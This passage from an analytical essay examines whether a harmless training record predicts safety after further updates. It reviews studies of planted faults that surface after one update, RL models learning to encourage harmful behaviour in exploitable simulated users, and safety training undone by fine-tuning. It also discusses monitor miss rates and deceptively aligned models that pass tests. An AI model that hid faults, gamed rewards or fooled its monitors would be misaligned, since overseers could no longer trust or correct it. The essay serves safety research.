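The planted faults mostly survived a change from Alpaca to Dolly, another collection of instructions, but a step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely triggered them. The method worked on both models with step sizes of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, but with 10⁻⁵ it didn't produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

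To test the prediction about spare parameters, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama to conceal random token sequences and reveal them after one update. They used LoRA and changed its rank to vary the number of trainable weights. As the rank rose from 2 to 16, the number of sequences the model could conceal rose roughly in proportion.

One step hardly changed the original models, which nobody had tampered with. For an ordinary model and a harmless batch of data, good behaviour before a step seems to predict good behaviour after it well. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in ordinary training, although they think milder forms might, such as a failure that appears after several harmless updates. They acknowledge that their fragile language models, unlike the ones in the proof, don't match the originals on every input, so a thorough enough test might have exposed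 them.

### Starts that looked harmless and diverged

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) gives more natural evidence, because nobody planted a fault in the models. It reports reinforcement learning on 11 chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. In an environment called Therapy Talk, the model counsels simulated users with problems such as substance abuse, and a second model supplies the reward by estimating how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users are "gameable", meaning that they want encouragement to do something harmful and are pleased to get it. The others are open to changing their behaviour. A judge scores how strongly each response encourages the harmful behaviour, and the main measure is the gap between average scores for gameable users and for the others.

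The Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights began with a gap of zero. The two larger ones showed little harmful exploitation during the 300 training steps. The 4-billion model's gap stayed flat for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above those of the 0.5- and 1.8-billion models. Predicting at each step that this model would not change would have been correct for about 150 steps, then wrong when the gap began to rise.

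A gap of zero is weaker than harmlessness, because a model that encouraged everyone equally would also have no gap. But the gap measures the fault that later appeared, and its initial value did not predict that fault. Eshuijs and colleagues also sampled 100 responses from each model before training. Model size predicted the outcome of training in Therapy Talk, but it had no statistically significant relationship with the gap in these initial responses. This evidence is indirect, because they compared the initial gap with model size and not with the final gap. Most of the seven safety benchmarks they examined also failed to predict the outcome. A sycophancy test predicted it in a similar environment called Action Advice, but not in Therapy Talk.

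The models' earlier training made a clear difference. Two models with 7 billion weights and no chat or safety training became about as exploitative in Therapy Talk as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from responses it has produced itself. If safety training has made harmful responses rare, there are few to reinforce. They add that methods that train a model on responses it didn't produce may lack this protection.

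That explanation matters for random networks, which are also harmless in the sense that they almost never produce a harmful sentence. If a random network learned only from its own samples, this rarity might protect it for a long time. But language models begin by learning to predict text that engineers supply, and each step raises the probability of whatever that text contains. Training reinforces a harmful passage with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ under the random network just as it does any other passage in the batch.

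*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that behaved alike but had different training histories. For each of three sizes of Qwen1.5, the researchers gave one copy safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained a second copy on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies complied with fewer than 1 in 200 of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The researchers then trained both on the same harmful examples and measured how often they complied. The table gives the average compliance rates over three runs, with the directly trained model first and the previously exposed one second.

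| Weights in the model | Before the harmful update | After 200 examples | After 800 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2% / 0.4% | 18.5% / 25.4% | 22.9% / 30.1% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.2% / 0.0% | 32.9% / 44.8% | 43.6% / 43.4% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 47.3% | 49.5% / 54.4% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

Earlier exposure made the clearest difference in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it added about 12 percentage points after 200 examples, but the difference had disappeared by 800 examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference after 200 examples was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The previously exposed models had also gone through an extra phase of training, so they differed from the others in both the amount and the content of their training.

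The directly trained models are a bigger problem for the induction than the difference between the two groups, because their good behaviour did not carry over to the next stage of training when the data changed. They had no earlier harmful fine-tuning and refused almost all harmful requests, but 200 bad examples were enough to make them comply with between a fifth and two fifths of such requests.

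The weights after a training step depend on the previous weights, the optimizer's internal state and the data. Behaviour reflects only some of the information in the weights, so two models that behave identically now can behave differently after the next step. An inductive step based only on current behaviour therefore leaves out part of what determines later behaviour.

### What a harmless record is worth

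For a model that doesn't change, a long record of harmless behaviour is some evidence that it will remain harmless. By Hubinger's calculation, if a model has behaved acceptably on m trials, the chance that it fails at least once in the next n is n/(m + n + 1). After 100,000 acceptable trials, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is just under 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the model has a fixed probability p of behaving acceptably, but training breaks this assumption. Testing the model once after each of 100,000 steps gives one trial each of 100,000 different models and none of the model that the next step will produce. The formula applies to that model only if the step leaves p unchanged, which is close to what the induction was supposed to prove.

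Engineers who assess critical software have long recognized this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a prediction from past failures is reliable only if the future process resembles the one that produced them. Fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They conclude that the only way to regain high confidence seems to be to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. Such a run can still miss many faults. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

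A later result gives a bound on how much an old system's record can support its replacement. Let p_A be the known probability that the old system fails on a given demand, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that the new system's expected probability of failure is at most

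1 − (1 − p_A)c.

With probability c, the new system fails at most as often as the old one. Otherwise nothing is known about it, and in the worst case it fails every time.

For a random network that only writes text, p_A is practically zero, so the bound becomes 1 − c. If engineers are 99.9 percent sure that a training step has made the network no worse, the bound is 0.1 percent. It would barely change if the old network failed once in a billion demands. A perfect starting record therefore adds almost nothing to the assurance, which comes almost entirely from c, a judgement about the step. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a worse model fails on every demand, which will rarely be true. A less pessimistic bound would need more information about what the step did.

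A long record can even make estimates of a new system's reliability less accurate if people carry it over uncritically. According to *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), the more data engineers have from an old system, the more slowly their estimate approaches the new system's true failure rate. Suppose an old model passed all 10,000 trials and its successor fails 10 percent of the time. If the successor fails 10 of its first 100 trials, an assessor who pools all the data and starts with a uniform prior estimates a failure rate of about 0.1 percent. An assessor who starts with the same prior but ignores the old record estimates about 11 percent. The paper recommends using expert judgement to estimate how much the change affected reliability.

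The early record of a network in training is also weak evidence because most of it comes from a time when the network couldn't have done harm. Suppose the network will eventually have either a good or a bad disposition, and we think the two equally likely. While it is incapable of harm, it is certain to behave harmlessly either way. After 100,000 such steps, the probability of a bad disposition is therefore still 50 percent.

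Observations are informative only when the model has opportunities to misbehave. If a badly disposed model would take 1 in 100 of them, then 100 opportunities without misbehaviour reduce the probability of a bad disposition from 50 to 27 percent, and 500 reduce it to 0.7 percent. This calculation assumes that the model stays the same and can't tell when it is being tested. If the badly disposed model were deceptively aligned, it would pass all 500 tests, and the probability would stay at 50 percent.

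### How small errors add up

If the record can't support the inductive step, engineers can check each new model instead. But the checks have to be extremely reliable, because a run contains so many of them. Suppose that each of 10,000 checks has a 10⁻⁴ chance of missing a new fault, and that the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 = 0.63.

To keep the total below 1 percent, each check would need a chance of missing a fault of about one in a million.

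Misses may not be independent. The chance of at least one miss in a run could be as low as 10⁻⁴ if misses cluster in the same few runs, and would be 100 percent if no run had more than one. Engineers therefore can't infer much about a whole run from a low error rate on single checks unless they also know how the errors are related. The error rate may also rise as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

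Harm can also build up without any single step looking bad. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, and each training step multiplies this rate by 1.05. Comparing each model with the next would reveal nothing alarming. After 142 steps the rate is about 1 in 1,000, and a test with 1,000 prompts still has a 36 percent chance of finding no harmful answers. After another 141 steps, nearly every answer is harmful. To catch this, engineers would have to compare each model with a fixed standard or a much older version, and use enough prompts to detect very low rates.

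### Checking for a precursor

One remedy is to look for something that goes wrong before the bad behaviour appears, which is the purpose of Hubinger's buffer condition. The condition mainly helps by giving the overseer more than one chance to catch a fault. Suppose that 1 step in 100 introduces a fault and that each check misses 1 percent of faults. If a fault makes the model catastrophic immediately, the overseer has one chance to notice it, and over 10,000 steps there is again a 63 percent chance that at least one fault gets through. If each fault stays visible as a precursor for five independent checks, the chance drops to about one in 100 million.

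That improvement depends on the checks being independent. If the same 1 percent of faults escape every check, five checks are no better than one, and the figure returns to 63 percent. A precursor therefore helps most if engineers can look for it in several unrelated ways.

The theorem from *Hair-Trigger Alignment* also implies that some faults have no precursor in behaviour, since two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the next update. To catch these faults, an overseer has to examine the weights or find out how the model reacts to training.

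The most direct way to predict whether a model will still be harmless after the next update is to apply that update to a copy and test the copy. A trial update on instructions from Alpaca would have exposed the fragile Llama, and one on instructions from Dolly would have revealed most of the faults, but one on mathematics problems would have made the model look robust. Engineers training a model can avoid this mistake because they know which batch comes next. A company that releases a model's weights can't know what data other people will use to train it.

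If engineers treat each update as a trial and test the new model before accepting it, their confidence in that model comes mostly from its own test and little from the harmlessness of the previous model.

DANGERLENS, the tool Yang and colleagues' paper is named after, is an attempt to look inside the model instead. It translates the model's internal activity at a given point in a response into the 20 words most closely associated with it. A second model then counts the words that name a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. In one example, a model refused a request while "phishing" appeared on the list. After training on 200 harmful examples, it answered the same request with text that contained "phishing".

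On average, the previously exposed models had slightly more such words on their lists, about one extra word for every nine lists in the 4-billion-parameter model. The exposed 7-billion-parameter model had fewer such words than its unexposed version in two of the eight categories of harm. A model also has to represent a danger to recognize and refuse it, so the tool is designed to separate harmful aims from warnings. These results suggest that a model's history leaves a measurable trace, but a difference this small would make it hard to set a pass mark for individual models.

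### Starting the induction later

Engineers could instead start the induction at the first checkpoint that can show the property they care about. Christiano's starting point, a human, meets this condition because a person can already exercise good judgement. With a network, engineers would have to wait until the model has real opportunities to misbehave, then test how it acts.

Such a base case takes work to establish. Under the formula for a fixed model, the estimated chance of a failure in the next 1,000 opportunities falls to 1 percent only after about 99,000 opportunities without a failure. Engineers would have to pause training to gather this evidence, because the formula doesn't apply to a model that is changing. Once training resumed, they would need a separate argument that each step preserved the property.

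The checkpoint must also come before the model can fake the property. Suppose a network can recognize its own mistakes by step 50,000, so engineers can test whether it reports them honestly, but doesn't understand its training well enough to deceive anyone until step 200,000. The engineers then have 150,000 steps in which an honest report is good evidence. If the network learned to deceive first, every test of honesty would come too late. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and for some properties the interval may be short. For example, a model that is corrigible in Christiano's sense has to predict what its overseer would object to, and that knowledge would also help it hide things from the overseer.

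The Qwen models in Therapy Talk started reinforcement learning late, after conversation and safety training. Safety training carried over to some extent, since chat models resisted exploitation better than models of the same size without it. But the 4-billion-parameter model also had safety training, and its gap did not stay at zero. In Action Advice and a third environment about politics, larger models became more exploitative than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in Therapy Talk. A later start can therefore give the induction a meaningful property, but whether that property survives still depends on the training that follows.

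Harmlessness at a checkpoint also doesn't show how the model was trained before then. Yang and colleagues' two groups of models both refused nearly every harmful request, so they would have looked equally suitable as starting points. To tell which group had learned from harmful examples, an overseer would need either a reliable way to detect this from the weights or a trustworthy account of the models' training.

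### Verified training records

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to produce such an account without relying on the developer's honesty. For each training step, the system records compact fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. It links the records in a signed chain, so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. It also repeats some steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared training procedure produces the recorded result.

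Their proof that an honest run always passes uses induction, with the starting weights as the base case. The verifier knows the exact initial weights and optimizer state. If the fingerprint after each step matches the one before the next step, and every step follows the declared procedure, the final weights are the ones this procedure produces from that start. The invariant is that the recorded state is the true state. A random network can satisfy it as fully as a trained one, because it doesn't depend on what the weights do.

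Repeating only some of the steps takes less computation but may miss isolated false steps. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of being repeated, repetition alone catches at least one of k false steps with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This probability is 1 percent for a single false step, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 459. In Liu and Sharma's tests, checking 1 percent of the steps detected nearly every case in which someone had added, removed or replaced as much data as published poisoning attacks require.

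Tests of the system used models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest model, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Frontier models are far larger. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a sealed program that signs the records.

Such a record would help with several of the problems in the 2026 experiments. An overseer who knew the harmful examples could check whether a model had been trained on them, and so distinguish Yang and colleagues' two groups. An overseer who could read the declared procedure would also notice a loss that rewarded bad behaviour after a future update, as in Bakman and colleagues' fragile models. Engineers can check a random initialization by regenerating it from its seed, and the record would extend that check to every later version of the network.

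However, the record shows only what the developer did to the network, not what the network learned as a result. Harmless-looking data can have unexpected effects. A verified record of a subliminal learning experiment would correctly list the number sequences, but an overseer who read them all would have no reason to suspect that the student had picked up its teacher's preferences.
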